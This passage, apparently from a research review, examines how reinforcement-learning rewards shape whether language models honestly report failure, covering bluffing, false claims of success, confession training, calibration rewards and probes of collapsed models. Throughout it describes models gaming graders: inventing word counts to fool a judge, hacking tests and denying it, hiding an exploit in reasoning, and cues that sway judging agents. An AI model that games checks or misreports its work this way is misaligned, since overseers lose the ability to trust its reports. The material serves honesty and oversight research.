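Bottman and Oblomkov cite another parallel, which is weaker than it looks. In *Euston*, Cheng, Dai and Sun (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to judge whether mathematical statements were true. After training, it called 51.5% of the true statements false, up from 38.5%. But before training, the model often ran out of space before giving a verdict. The published figures imply that it gave a verdict on only about 60% of the true statements, and that about 65% of those verdicts were "false". After training, it gave a verdict nearly every time, and a smaller share of its verdicts on true statements were wrong.

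### When the trainer can check "correct" after all

Choosing between a reward that is too low and one that is too high is easier if the trainer has a better test of correctness than the model does. In *Beyond the Verdict*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Arbiter, a 35-billion-parameter model, to judge competitive programming solutions. Arbiter could write and run its own tests but never saw the official ones, which the trainer used to score its verdicts. A verdict of "accepted" earned 1 if the program passed the official tests and 0 if it failed. A false "accepted" therefore earned nothing unless the official tests missed the bug.

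Arbiter's reward still requires evidence of failure. When the researchers scored only the verdict, the judge stopped investigating, because about 85% of the training programs were faulty and rejecting most of them earned a good reward. The average number of tool calls fell from 4.9 to below one, while accuracy on separate validation programs stayed between 56 and 58%. In the final version, a correct rejection without a counterexample earned only 0.05. The judge could earn up to 0.20 for producing a legal test input, and another 0.75 only if that input made the program fail.

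Over the whole of training, the share of faulty programs for which the judge found a working counterexample rose from 40.6% to 62.7%, and the accuracy of its verdicts rose from 71.4% to 87.4% on a benchmark where a third of the programs were acceptable. Deng and colleagues also tried deducting 0.5 for a false "accepted" but did not keep the deduction. On the harder programs, it raised the share of acceptances that were right from 77.8% to 81.0% but lowered the share of correct programs that the judge recognized from 76.7% to 62.9%.

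A program can pass every official test and still be wrong. Deng and colleagues describe cases in which a valid counterexample revealed such an error, and they gave the judge an extra reward of 0.10 for finding one. Most agent work has no comparable set of hidden tests.

### Paying generously first, then cutting the payment

Whether a ratio is safe depends on the model's current success rate, so one that is too low for an untrained model may be safe after some training. Bottman and Oblomkov therefore propose starting with a high reward for proven failures, then reducing it once the improved success rate keeps $pr/b$ above 1. By then the model's behavior on the other kind of task should also have settled, which avoids the early fall in honesty.

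At depth 2, they trained the Datalog model for 100 updates at a ratio of 3, which raised its success rate from 0.77 to 0.87. They then lowered the reward so that the ratio was 0.95 for the original model and 1.06 for the improved one. The improved model stayed 89 to 99% honest for the next 100 updates. Models trained with the lower reward from the start fell to 6 to 48% honest before recovering. Starting with the higher reward therefore avoided a temporary drop in honesty here, but it didn't change which side of the threshold the runs ended on.

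The generous phase made a larger difference at depth 3, where it consisted of 200 updates that rewarded only valid proofs and refutations. This raised the success rate from 0.66 to 0.77. The researchers then trained both the original and the improved model for 160 updates with the same rewards, 0.6 for an unsupported claim and 0.831 for a valid refutation.

| Starting point | Ratio at this payment | Lowest honesty, three seeds | Honesty at the end, three seeds |
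|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.92 | 4–15% | 20–47% |
| After the generous phase | 1.07 | at least 67% | 78–82% |

All three seeds in the second row started from the same improved model, so they don't show how reliably the generous phase works. That model had also received 200 more updates in total. The original model was still recovering at the end, so longer training might have closed some of the gap.

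The checker matters during the generous phase too. When the researchers replaced the checker with the lottery for the first 100 updates at depth 2, the success rate didn't improve. After they cut the payment and restored the checker, honesty fell to 29% before recovering to 83%.

They did not try the schedule on code, where it would be most useful. On Datalog, a trainer could keep the reward high throughout, because it did so little harm. On code, the higher reward in the first phase would either stay below the ceiling, where the model improves only slowly, or exceed it and teach the model to call correct programs buggy, a habit the later phase would have to undo.

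### How dividing by the standard deviation moves the threshold

All of these runs used GRPO without dividing by the group's standard deviation. With that division, training no longer simply favours the verdict with the higher average reward. The worked calculation showed this for groups of two, and Bottman and Oblomkov computed the effect for groups of eight on their depth-2 Datalog model.

Suppose $b$ is 0.6 and $r$ is 0.65, and a group on an underivable goal contains one false claim and seven refutations. If all seven refutations are valid, the false claim's advantage is −0.04 before dividing by the standard deviation. The rewards are almost equal, so the standard deviation is tiny and the division turns −0.04 into −2.65. If one of the refutations is invalid, the false claim's advantage is about +0.04 before the division and +0.18 after it, because the invalid refutation earns 0 and makes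 the rewards vary much more. The two groups would nearly cancel out without the division, but with it the group that penalises the false claim counts about 15 times as much as the other.

For the depth-2 model, many goals were easy enough for groups of the first kind to dominate. The computed threshold was close to $r=b$, which corresponds to a ratio of 0.77 instead of 1. The division would therefore lower the threshold for honesty in this case. The researchers trained no models with the division, so this calculation is untested.

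In other settings the division favours guessing because it cancels the size of a penalty, as in the earlier example with groups of two. Che and colleagues show that this also happens in larger groups when the model almost always abstains, since a group then contains at most one answer. A penalty of 4.5 should teach the model to answer only when it is at least 82% likely to be right, but in this case training favours answering whenever that likelihood is above 50%.

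For plain pass/fail rewards, Bay and Yearick show that training without the division maximizes the success rate, while training with it maximizes an arcsine function of the success rate. The arcsine function gives very hard and very easy tasks the extra weight described earlier, so a trainer who uses the original GRPO can't work out the threshold from the average success rate alone.

### Whether collapsed models can still tell the difference

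A model that calls every goal derivable may have lost the ability to tell which goals are derivable, or it may still have that ability but no longer use it in its answers. Only the second case resembles a bluff, in which the evidence against the claim is available to the model. To tell the two cases apart, Bottman and Oblomkov used a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations. The probe, trained on the depth-2 model before reinforcement learning, separated derivable from underivable goals with 99% accuracy. They then applied it unchanged to ten models that had collapsed.

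In all ten collapsed models, the probe still scored derivable goals higher than underivable ones, with an AUROC between 0.92 and 0.99 (chance is 0.5). The models therefore still contained information about which goals were derivable, even though their answers contradicted it. At depth 3, where the probe was only 90% accurate to begin with, the AUROC was between about 0.90 and 0.95.

In the collapsed models, however, training had moved the scores of underivable goals towards those of derivable ones. With its original cutoff, the probe misclassified 55 to 98% of underivable goals as derivable, much as the models themselves did. In models that ended honest, the probe was still 91 to 99.6% accurate. A developer who fitted such a probe before training and kept the old cutoff would therefore miss most of the false claims in a collapsed model, although they could still be found from the ranking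 of the scores.

The probe reads the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model writes anything, so its result doesn't depend on the wording of the answer. But the fact that a classifier can extract the distinction doesn't show that the model used it when choosing its verdict. The researchers did not run the probe on the code models, where the false claim would be that a buggy program is correct.

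## Training that rewards success and ignores failure reports

The code task in the previous section rewarded false claims by design. If an exact checker instead rejects every false claim, a bluff and an honest failure report both earn 0, so the reward doesn't directly favor either. Feng and colleagues, at Stanford and Anthropic, trained models with this kind of reward after teaching them to report failure. The trained models solved similar shares of the problems, but some reported most of their failures and others reported few.

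### The Countdown task

In Countdown, a model gets four numbers and a target and must write an arithmetic expression that uses each number once and equals the target. A program evaluates the expression exactly, so the false-acceptance rate $f$ is 0.

The researchers first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 865 correct solutions and 135 failure reports. To make each failure report, they gave a model an impossible target, stopped its search after at least eight attempts, and added a short ending admitting failure. They then trained the fine-tuned model for 300 updates with Dr. GRPO, in groups of eight attempts. A correct expression received a reward of 1 and everything else received 0. They repeated this second stage 20 times with different random seeds, which changed the order of the problems and the sampling of the attempts.

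To measure honesty, they sampled 24 responses from each trained model on each of 20 problems that the starting model had failed and admitted failing. A program searched the reasoning for admissions of failure, using phrases such as "haven't found", "closest" and "give up". The disclosure rate is the share of failed responses with such an admission, excluding the few that hit the length limit. A person also labelled 97 responses, and these labels matched the program's on 80, with no false positives. The program therefore seems mainly to miss admissions that are worded unusually.

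In one problem, the target is 10 and the numbers are 3, 5, 18 and 19. (A solution is 5 × (3 − (19 − 18)).) One response tried several combinations and ended with "No exact solution turned up in this search." Another submitted 18 + 19 − 3 × 5, which is 22, without comment. A third correctly stated that 18 − 5 − 3 is 10, followed this with "Yes!", and then submitted 18 − 5 − 3 + 5, which is 15. The third response makes a false claim of success, though it may come from confusion rather than bluffing.

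### Similar skill, different honesty

Across the 20 runs, the disclosure rate ranged from 25.7% to 90.3%, while the share of problems solved stayed between 34% and 49%. Feng and colleagues found a similar or larger range of disclosure rates in most of their other settings. In the shortest-path task, the model must find the shortest route through a small grid.

| Setting | Runs | Disclosure rate | Problems solved |
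|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 20 | 26–90% | 34–49% |
| Countdown, OLMo-2-1B | 20 | 7–90% | 38–49% |
| Shortest path, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 20 | 0–99% | 46–61% |
| Countdown, Qwen2.5-7B | 19 | 0–77% | 15–56% |
| Countdown, Qwen2.5-32B, told to report failure | 8 | 6–63% | 30–62% |
| Countdown, Qwen2.5-1.5B, trained with PPO | 8 | 67–81% | 23–26% |

The choice of problems doesn't explain the range. On 80 other Countdown problems, which played no part in that choice, the 20 runs disclosed between 12% and 88% of their failures.

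The 32B model had no fine-tuning on failure reports, and before training it admitted failure only when the prompt told it to. The ranges for the 7B and 32B models are harder to interpret because their skill also varied a lot between runs.

Failed responses that did not admit failure either made no claim of success or presented the wrong answer as correct. False claims of success made up 9 to 28% of finished failures in the 20 runs of the 1.5B model, and 2 to 59% in the 19 runs of the 7B model. Training the 7B model with the same reward and procedure could therefore produce a model that hardly ever made false claims or one that made them in most of its failures.

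Some model families showed no large spread. The disclosure rate stayed high in every run of Phi-4 and varied little in a 1.5B Qwen model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-3B didn't clearly show the pattern either. But the researchers trained each of these models only three times, so they could easily have missed a spread that twenty runs would reveal.

### What zero reward for both endings does to honesty

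According to the payoff calculation, an agent has no reason to bluff about a failure it can see if the grader never makes mistakes. The results for the 1.5B model on Countdown fit this. The starting model disclosed 67.7% of its failures, and the 20 trained models disclosed 62.8% on average. Ten of them had higher disclosure rates than the starting model and ten had lower rates, whereas a reward that consistently taught bluffing should have lowered the rate in most of them. On the shortest-path task, the starting model admitted failure in only 9 of 75 responses, yet at least one run ended with a disclosure rate of 99%, although the reward gave no credit for admitting failure.

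In the 7B models, though, the plain reward probably did lower honesty. They disclosed 32% of their failures on average after ordinary training, compared with 80% when a penalty kept them close to the starting model. Longer training may also lower honesty. When the researchers continued three of the 1.5B runs to 600 updates, disclosure rates fell to 4%, 0% and 0%. Broader detectors still found admissions in 10 to 22% of failures, so part of the fall was a change of wording. In five 7B runs continued to the same point, disclosure rates still ranged from 0 to 92%.

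One possible reason for a decline is that an honest report of failure ends the search. A model that writes "no exact solution turned up" is certain to get 0 reward, whereas a model that tries a few more combinations might find the answer. Reporting failure therefore has a lower expected reward than further work, even though it gets the same reward as a bluff.

In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four models on mathematics problems that all had answers, so "I don't know" always earned 0 and an attempt sometimes earned 1. They report that this training could reduce refusals on unanswerable questions by more than 80%. After training, the three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters refused at most 9% of such questions in any of three tests. A model that said "I don't know" during this training gave up an answer that might have been right,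 whereas most of the failure reports in Countdown came after a long search had already failed.

### How small differences grow during training

Runs can end with very different disclosure rates even when they use the same seed and data. Feng and colleagues kept both fixed and changed only how the computer divided each batch of 32 attempts into smaller pieces. This wouldn't affect the update in exact arithmetic, but it changes the order in which the computer rounds and adds numbers. Across six ways of dividing the batch, the final disclosure rate ranged from 19% to 85%. Repeating a run with the same division on the same type of hardware reproduced it exactly.

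Runs could also diverge late in training. The researchers saved one model halfway through training and continued from it ten times, changing only the random sampling of later attempts. The ten continuations ended with disclosure rates from 11% to 88%. This was the widest range in eight such tests. The typical spread was much smaller, with a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points.

The same happens to behavior unrelated to honesty. In another experiment, the researchers added the sentence "Thanks for the question." to a random half of the fine-tuning examples, then trained on task success as before. Afterward, the models' rates of using it ranged from 0 to 90%. When the researchers tied the sentence to a visible label in the prompt, 19 of 20 models followed the rule perfectly after 300 updates, although the sentence did not affect the reward. A clear rule was enough to make the behavior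 last. The rule "admit it when you have failed" is less clear to a model, because nothing in the prompt marks an attempt as a failure.

But in Countdown, the main problem seems to be beginning a failure report, rather than lacking a verdict on the attempt. The researchers cut off failed responses from the trained models just after the last attempt, then let the models continue with different text added. Adding the paragraph break that came before failure reports in the fine-tuning examples raised the share of admissions from 71% to 83% and cut the spread between runs by more than half. Adding a message that the checker had rejected the answer brought little further improvement, but supplying the first two words of a report had a larger effect. In the study by Sethi and colleagues, by contrast, the model admitted tool failures much more often once a result carried a clear error status. The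 paragraph break is specific to this format, though, and the models almost never produced it at that point on their own.

It is also risky to compare rewards using only one run each, as several of the experiments in earlier sections did, because results vary between runs. *Why2Speak* (2026) trained a model three times with each of two rewards and measured how much its behaviour depended on its written reasoning. The results varied more between runs with the same reward than between the two rewards, and for one reward the measured effect changed sign between runs.

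### The indirect push against reports

Even with an exact checker, GRPO gives failure reports negative credit in any group that also contains a success. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that GRPO assigns this credit without separating the tokens that caused the outcome from the rest, so a report is penalized for the failed search before it.

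The penalty for a failed attempt depends on how many other attempts in the group succeed. If a share $s$ of the attempts succeeds, the average reward is $s$, so every failed attempt has an advantage of $-s$ in Dr. GRPO. The words of an honest failure report get an advantage of −0.125 if one of eight attempts succeeds, and −0.875 if seven do. Training therefore discourages these reports most strongly on problems that the model usually solves.

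Training can discourage tool use in a similar way. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) proves that the total credit for an agent's tool calls is negative exactly when failed attempts contain more tool-call text per turn than successful ones. This can happen even if most attempts succeed, and training also penalizes calls that worked properly before a later mistake. The total was negative in most batches of the paper's training runs. Failure reports are a more extreme case because they appear only in failed attempts.

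How much this push changes behaviour is still unclear. In the pilot described earlier, Feng and colleagues shielded the words of the report from the penalty and saw a rise of 19 points, with a 95% interval from 2 to 37. The three larger follow-ups gave average changes of +5, +4.5 and −0.6 points. The upper ends of their intervals fall between 15 and 22 points, so a useful effect is still possible, but the pilot's result looks lucky. None of the follow-ups showed that shielding reduces the spread between runs.

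The researchers also tried removing the negative credit from failed attempts. This did not detectably reduce the spread, and it lowered the share of problems solved by about 6 percentage points. The indirect push follows from the arithmetic, but it doesn't explain why only some runs end in honest reporting.

### Rewarding reports before they disappear

The obvious remedy is to reward honest failure reports. Feng and colleagues tried this in a few small experiments and found that a direct reward could create or restore reporting if the model still sometimes admitted failure. In programming tasks where the model had stopped reporting failure, the reward alone did not bring back any failure reports that matched the real test results.

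Reinforcement learning can only make a behavior more likely if the model produces it during training. One of the Countdown runs samples 9,600 attempts. If a model admits failure once in 1,000 attempts, the run will contain about ten admissions to reinforce. If it admits failure once in 100,000 attempts, there is about a 90% chance that the run will contain none, and then a reward of 0.1 and a reward of 1 have the same effect. The same limit explains why Granite never learned to abstain on MATH in the experiments by Jha and colleagues.

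*The Invisible Leash* (2025) found a related limit in problem-solving, where reinforcement learning with checkable rewards mostly made models better at questions they could already solve in some attempts. On a puzzle about counting legs, the trained model solved 28% of questions at the first attempt and the original solved 4%. But with 1,024 attempts per question, the original solved 40% and the trained model only 30%. Training had made the model's usual answers more reliable, but it no longer produced some of the rare ones. The study did find some newly solvable questions, so the limit isn't absolute for skills that a model can build up gradually.

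Rewarding "I don't know" from early in training avoids the problem. Shi and colleagues replaced 10% of their training problems with unanswerable versions and gave a reward of 1 for answering "I don't know" to those. The three larger models then refused 70 to 99% of unanswerable questions in the three tests. Their accuracy on answerable problems usually fell by less than 5 points, and by 8 at most. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, refused only 1 to 4% of unanswerable mathematics questions, possibly because it wrote "I don't know" too rarely for the reward to have an effect.

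This remedy rewarded "I don't know" only on questions without an answer, so a model that failed on a solvable problem still got no reward for admitting it. Another model, o3-mini, had written the unanswerable questions by altering real problems, and the researchers found that about 13% of the alterations in a sample they checked by hand were faulty.

Rewarding honest reports directly also requires a reliable way to recognise them. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* describes training models to make explicit admissions, which the trainer can score separately from the task.

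### Keeping a model close to its starting point

Feng and colleagues' main remedy does without a definition of honesty. They penalize the model for drifting away from the starting model, but only on failed attempts in the correct format. They call this failure-conditional reference anchoring. For each token in such an attempt, the penalty is

$$\beta\,(e^{r}-r-1),\qquad r=\log\frac{p_{\text{start}}}{p_{\text{now}}},$$

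where $p_{\text{start}}$ and $p_{\text{now}}$ are the probabilities that the starting model and the current model give the token. If they are equal, $r$ is 0 and so is the penalty. If the probability has fallen from 0.4 to 0.2, the bracket is about 0.31, and if it has risen from 0.2 to 0.4, the bracket is about 0.19. The researchers set $\beta$ to 0.04 and compared runs with and without the penalty that used the same seeds.

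| Setting | Pairs of runs | Spread of disclosure, relative to no penalty | Average disclosure, without → with penalty | Change in problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 1.5B | 20 | 47% | 63% → 68% | −6.0 points |
| Shortest path, 1.5B | 20 | 30% | no clear change | −8.3 points |
| Countdown, 7B | 19 | 32% | 32% → 80% | +6.9 points |

The spread, measured as the standard deviation between runs, fell by at least half in every setting. Part of the reduction in 1.5B Countdown came from the anchored models learning more slowly, since runs differ less early in training. Compared with unanchored models at about the same solve rate, the anchored models still had a 36% smaller spread.

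At 7B, the penalty cut false claims of success from 27% to 14% of failures, and silent failures fell from 21% to 2%. At 1.5B, it made the models more alike, but false claims stayed at 18% on average. The gain in problems solved at 7B is encouraging, but it comes from one model on one task, and Feng and colleagues don't claim that the penalty has no drawbacks for larger models.

Applying the penalty only to the report would leave the model free to change how it solves problems, so it should lose fewer correct solutions. One test applied the penalty only to the text after the last attempt, and another only to 16 tokens around the point where a report could begin. Neither detectably reduced the spread, but both covered so little text that the penalty may have been too weak. Applying it only to the failed reasoning worked about as well as the full version and reduced the number of problems solved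 by about as much. This would explain the trade-off at 1.5B, since getting better at the task requires changing the reasoning that the penalty holds in place.

The timing of the penalty may also matter. In ten models trained with the penalty for 150 updates, keeping it on for another 150 halved the variation between continuations, compared with switching it off. Introducing it halfway through a run reduced the variation less, and that reduction could have been due to chance.

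Anchoring preserves whatever the starting model does, so it is useful only if that model already reports its failures. Even combined with a direct reward for honest reports, it did not reliably keep reports accurate when the researchers rewarded a programming model for claiming that its tests had passed. Penalties for drift may also have side effects on a model's written reasoning. Golechha, Black and Bloom, of the UK's AI Security Institute, compared two training runs in which models learned to exploit flaws in a programming environment. When exploiting the flaws, the model trained with such a penalty wrote reasoning that didn't match what it did, while the model trained without one reasoned openly about the exploit. The comparison is weak evidence about the penalty because it has only one run on each side, and Feng and colleagues' runs differed considerably under identical rewards.

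## Scoring the report separately from the task

If training doesn't reward a model for admitting failure, the habit is unreliable, since Feng and colleagues found that random sampling alone can strengthen or erase it. Rewarding admissions as part of the task reward makes them compete with claims of success. Two methods reduce this competition. OpenAI trains models to write a second output, called a confession, and scores it only for honesty. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) has the model state its confidence with each answer and scores both the answer and the confidence.

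### What a model confesses, and who grades it

Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI introduced confessions in 2025 and tested them on GPT-5-Thinking. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, explain the reasoning and add new results. The training works as follows:

1. The model answers the user, and the usual graders score the answer for correctness, style, safety and so on.
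2. A system message then asks for a confession. The model lists the objectives that a good answer should have met and says, with reasons, whether its answer met each one. It also lists uncertainties, conflicts and judgement calls.
3. A language model acting as judge scores the confession for honesty. It needs no answer key, so OpenAI can ask for confessions in any training environment, not only in tests designed to tempt the model.
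4. The model receives the confession reward on top of its task reward. If it cheated and admits it, it keeps whatever the cheating earned.

The seemingly perverse last step makes admitting the failure worthwhile. In an example from Barak and colleagues, the model has a 10% chance of solving a coding problem and a 50% chance of fooling the grader with a hack. Suppose the confession is worth up to 1, and the judge accepts 80% of honest confessions and 50% of false denials. The table compares OpenAI's rule with one that cancels the task reward when the model admits to hacking.

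| Strategy | Task reward kept | Task reward cancelled after an admission |
|---|---|---|
| Hack, then admit it | **1.3** | 0.8 |
| Hack, then deny it | 1.0 | **1.0** |
| Attempt the task, then report honestly | 0.9 | 0.9 |

If an admission cancels the task reward, the best strategy is to hack and lie about it. If the task reward stays, the hack earns 0.5 either way, and only the confession reward separates honesty from denial. In general, honesty pays when

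$$v > w,$$

where $v$ is the chance that the judge accepts an honest admission and $w$ the chance that it accepts a false denial. The acceptance probability $q$ of the original claim has dropped out. This matters most when $q$ is 1, the case in which the worked calculation found no reasonable honesty payment.

The table also shows a drawback of separate rewards, which is that hacking remains the best strategy. With a better judge, cancelling the reward would be the better rule. If the judge accepted only 20% of denials, hacking and denying would earn 0.7, less than the 0.9 for an honest attempt. The case for separate rewards is therefore strongest when the judge is easy to fool.

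Barak and colleagues give two reasons to expect $v$ to exceed $w$. A model that hacked a test can show how it did so, which is easier than inventing a convincing denial. It is also easier for the judge to check one specific admission than to search an answer for every possible fault.

### A judge that could not count words

The best evidence for this comes from an experiment that deliberately used a weak judge. The tasks constrained the number of words in each sentence, and the same model judged both the answers and the confessions. It was bad at counting, and the model in training learned to exploit that by writing the required word count after each sentence.

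One prompt asked for a letter from a chef trying a new sport, with sentences alternating between 12 and 18 words. In the published English translation, a sentence about tennis is labeled "(12)" but has 20 words. In its confession, the model marked the word-count objective as not met and noted that the first sentence didn't seem to have 12 words either.

As training went on, the judge got worse at spotting answers that broke the constraint. The accuracy of the confessions rose to nearly 100%, even though the same judge graded them. This is encouraging because the model learned to fool the judge about the task but not about the confession. But word counts are an easy case, since anyone can verify the admission by counting the words in one sentence. The experiment also had no control run that trained the answers but not the confessions, so some of the improvement might have happened anyway.

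### What the training changed

Barak and colleagues also compared confessions before and after a newer round of training, using tests unlike the training tasks. Each test targeted one kind of misbehaviour. A separate judge recorded whether the model, in its confession, gave the misbehaviour as the reason for a failed objective, mentioned it elsewhere, said it was unsure, left it out or denied it.

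When the model had behaved well, confession training made little difference, because the untrained model rarely accused itself falsely. When it had misbehaved, the trained model was more likely to report a failed objective and less likely to say only that it was unsure. That makes its confessions more useful but not clearly more honest, since the model may just be checking its work more carefully. To show that confession training removes lies, an experiment would have to start with a model that lies in its confessions.

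The results got worse on one test, which told the model it would not be deployed if it scored above 50%. Most of the confessions counted as failures there were borderline. The model admitted submitting wrong answers but did not say it had done so to stay under the limit.

Other researchers question whether the same weights should produce both the answer and the confession. *Split Personality Training* (2026) says that confession training could in theory make a model worse at its tasks, because it changes the weights that also produce the answer. It instead trains honest reporting into an adapter, a small set of extra weights that is switched off while the main model works. Barak and colleagues see an advantage in shared weights, because the model can use the internal activations that produced its answer when it confesses, including reasoning it never wrote down. They have not yet measured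 how much this helps.

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) compared an observer trained to detect misbehaviour with a model fine-tuned for honesty and prompted to answer through a marked honest channel. The observer had a mean AUROC of 0.907, and the honest channel 0.884. The honest channel did better on sycophancy and on responses to harmful pressure, but worse on reward hacking (0.965 against 0.985), the closest of these tests to a false claim of success. The gap is small, and the comparison doesn't directly test OpenAI's method, because the honesty training used example responses from a different model instead of rewarding the model's own confessions.

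### A reward for accurate confidence

Damani and colleagues' method is RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), which earlier sections mentioned as a source of stated confidence. The model reasons, answers, analyses what could be wrong, and then states a confidence $\hat p$ between 0 and 1. Let $z$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The reward is

$$R = z-(\hat p-z)^2.$$

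The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure of error in forecasts. A right answer earns $1-(1-\hat p)^2$ and a wrong one earns $-\hat p^2$. If the answer is right with probability $p$, the average reward is therefore

$$p\left[1-(1-\hat p)^2\right]-(1-p)\hat p^2 = 2p\hat p-\hat p^2 = p^2-(\hat p-p)^2.$$

The last term, including its minus sign, is never positive, so the model does best by stating $\hat p = p$, which makes the term zero. The model then earns $p^2$ on average.

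| Chance that the answer is right | States 100% | States the true chance | States 0% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | −0.5 | 0.06 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.56 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

If the model knows its work is wrong, claiming full confidence earns −1, while honestly stating 0% earns 0. The two outer columns match a scheme from the worked calculation. Claiming full confidence earns $2p-1$ on average, the same as answering under a penalty of 1, and stating 0% earns the same as abstaining for a reward of 0. RLCR also lets the model state any confidence between those two, and stating it accurately earns at least as much on average as either extreme.

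The reward is also higher on average when the agent finds out whether its work is right. The coding agent that can't start its tests gives its patch a 50% chance of being right and earns 0.25 on average. If it manages to run a conclusive set of tests, it can state 100% or 0% depending on the result, and its average rises to 0.5 even if it never fixes a broken patch. A pass/fail reward gives nothing for the check alone.

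This reward gives a model little incentive to attempt very hard tasks. Raising the chance of success from 0 to 5% adds 0.05 to a pass/fail reward but only 0.0025 to this one. If attempts carry a penalty, a model trained this way might give up on such tasks earlier than its developer wants.

### Why correctness has to stay in the reward

If the trainer scores only the confidence, a model that reports its confidence honestly gets an average reward of $-p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability that its answer is correct. This is highest when $p$ is 0 or 1, and on a hard question the model can much more easily give an answer that is sure to be wrong than one that is sure to be right. Damani and colleagues tried this on a model they had already trained with pass/fail rewards. It learned to give empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence, which made it perfectly calibrated with zero accuracy.

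They prove that the reward for a right answer must be at least as large as the greatest advantage the confidence score can give to a wrong one. A reward of 1 is just enough for the Brier score, but no finite reward is enough for the logarithmic score, another common measure. With natural logarithms and a reward of 1 for correctness, an answer with a 50% chance of being right earns about −0.19 on average, even when the model states its confidence honestly. A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence earns 0, which is better unless the chance of being right exceeds about 65%.

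A small experiment confirmed this. The model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and had to predict the next draw or give an invalid answer with 0% confidence. The version trained with the logarithmic score almost always gave the invalid answer and got nothing right. The Brier version got 34.4% right and was well calibrated. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, the logarithmic version avoided this failure and got 59.5% right, so the flaw in the reward doesn't always show up in training.

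A trainer can also keep the two rewards fully separate by applying the confidence score only to the words of the analysis and the confidence. Damani and colleagues tried this, starting from the pass/fail model. Accuracy stayed at 62.0%, but the confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.53 against 0.69 for RLCR. Training on both rewards together may work better, or the pass/fail model may have been a poor starting point.

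### Accuracy and calibration under RLCR

The main experiments used Qwen2.5-7B. One version was trained on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, two thirds of which were missing some or all of the relevant paragraphs, and another on 15,000 mathematics problems with numerical answers. Calibration error is averaged over groups of answers with similar stated confidence. Each cell in the table below lists the pass/fail model's result first and the RLCR model's second.

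| Model and training data | Accuracy, same kind of task | Calibration error, same kind of task | Accuracy, other tasks | Calibration error, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | 63.0% → 62.1% | 0.37 → 0.03 | 53.9% → 56.2% | 0.46 → 0.21 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 72.9% → 72.7% | 0.26 → 0.10 | 52.5% → 50.9% | 0.49 → 0.25 |
| OLMo-2-7B, HotpotQA | 61.7% → 61.3% | 0.38 → 0.09 | 50.8% → 49.3% | 0.48 → 0.20 |
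| Qwen3-8B, HotpotQA | 62.7% → 61.8% | 0.36 → 0.23 | 65.5% → 65.6% | 0.29 → 0.17 |

RLCR barely lowered accuracy on the tasks it was trained on, and it reduced calibration error in every row. Changing the reward reduced the error much more than changing the prompt. On HotpotQA, asking the model trained with pass/fail rewards to analyse its uncertainty lowered its error only from 0.37 to 0.34, while the RLCR model had an error of 0.09 even without the analysis.

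But a model can have a low calibration error without being able to pick out its own failures. A model that is right 62% of the time would be perfectly calibrated if it gave 62% confidence for every answer, and its average squared error would be about 0.24. On HotpotQA, the RLCR models had errors of 0.21 for Qwen2.5, 0.24 for OLMo-2 and 0.28 for Qwen3, so only Qwen2.5 beat a constant guess. This is a demanding comparison, because choosing the right constant requires knowing the test results. But the AUROC for OLMo-2 and Qwen3 was also only 0.58, not far above chance. In these two models, most of the improvement probably came from lower confidence overall.

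On mathematics, a separate classifier trained to predict whether the pass/fail model was right distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than RLCR did (AUROC 0.78 against 0.67), but it needed a second model of the same size. RLCR matched the classifier after some supervised training on written analyses of uncertainty. RLCR also did worse than GracefulRL in the earlier comparison by Arora and colleagues.

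Models trained with RLCR were still overconfident on tasks outside their training. When Damani and colleagues sampled several answers to one question, the models' confidence in mutually exclusive answers often added up to more than 100%.

### When the grader of the report is wrong

Confession training depends on $v$ being larger than $w$, but a judge that shares the model's mistake can make $v$ the smaller of the two. In *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026), an expensive frontier judge praised a bug in the handling of intervals that touch. When it tried the task itself, it succeeded in only one of three attempts, and its answers contained versions of the same misconception. A smaller, cheaper judge succeeded all three times and was harder to fool. If the frontier judge graded confessions, it would probably accept a denial of this bug and doubt an honest admission.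 Testing a judge on the task beforehand is cheap, since twelve calls cost about 3 pence for the smaller judge and 15 pence for the larger.

The confession itself might also sway the judge. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) planted cues in the material that judging agents read, and even a hedged remark with no authority behind it reversed about 10% of their correct verdicts. A model in training writes its own confession, and reinforcement learning would favour any phrasing that swayed the judge. The word-count experiment found no sign of this, but it tested only one simple kind of task.

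Judges can also be too suspicious. *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One* (2026) gave models a verified record and asked them whether a report was honest. Qwen 72B identified every lying reporter but cleared only 62% of honest ones in one situation and 42% in another. Qwen 32B caught slightly fewer liars, 93 to 94%, but cleared more honest reporters, 76 to 84%. A judge that rejects 38% of truthful claims of success could teach a model to confess to failures that never happened, if it accepted those false confessions more often than the truthful claims. In OpenAI's word-count experiment, however, the judge was usually right about answers that met the constraint.

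RLCR has no separate judge for the report. It scores the agent's stated confidence by how well it predicts the grader's verdict on the answer, so the grader's errors affect that score too. If the grader accepts 20% of wrong patches, an agent that knows its patch is wrong earns the most by stating 20% confidence, and an agent whose patch has a 50% chance of being right should state 60%. If the agent can see that the grader skips the tests its patch fails, it earns a reward of 1 by claiming full confidence in broken work. A confession judge who reads the transcript could still reward an honest report in that case.

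### When the model does not know that it failed

Barak and colleagues found that models are more likely to leave out a failure when they were confused than when they misbehaved on purpose. This follows from the argument for confessions, because a model that hasn't detected a mistake has no evidence of it to report.

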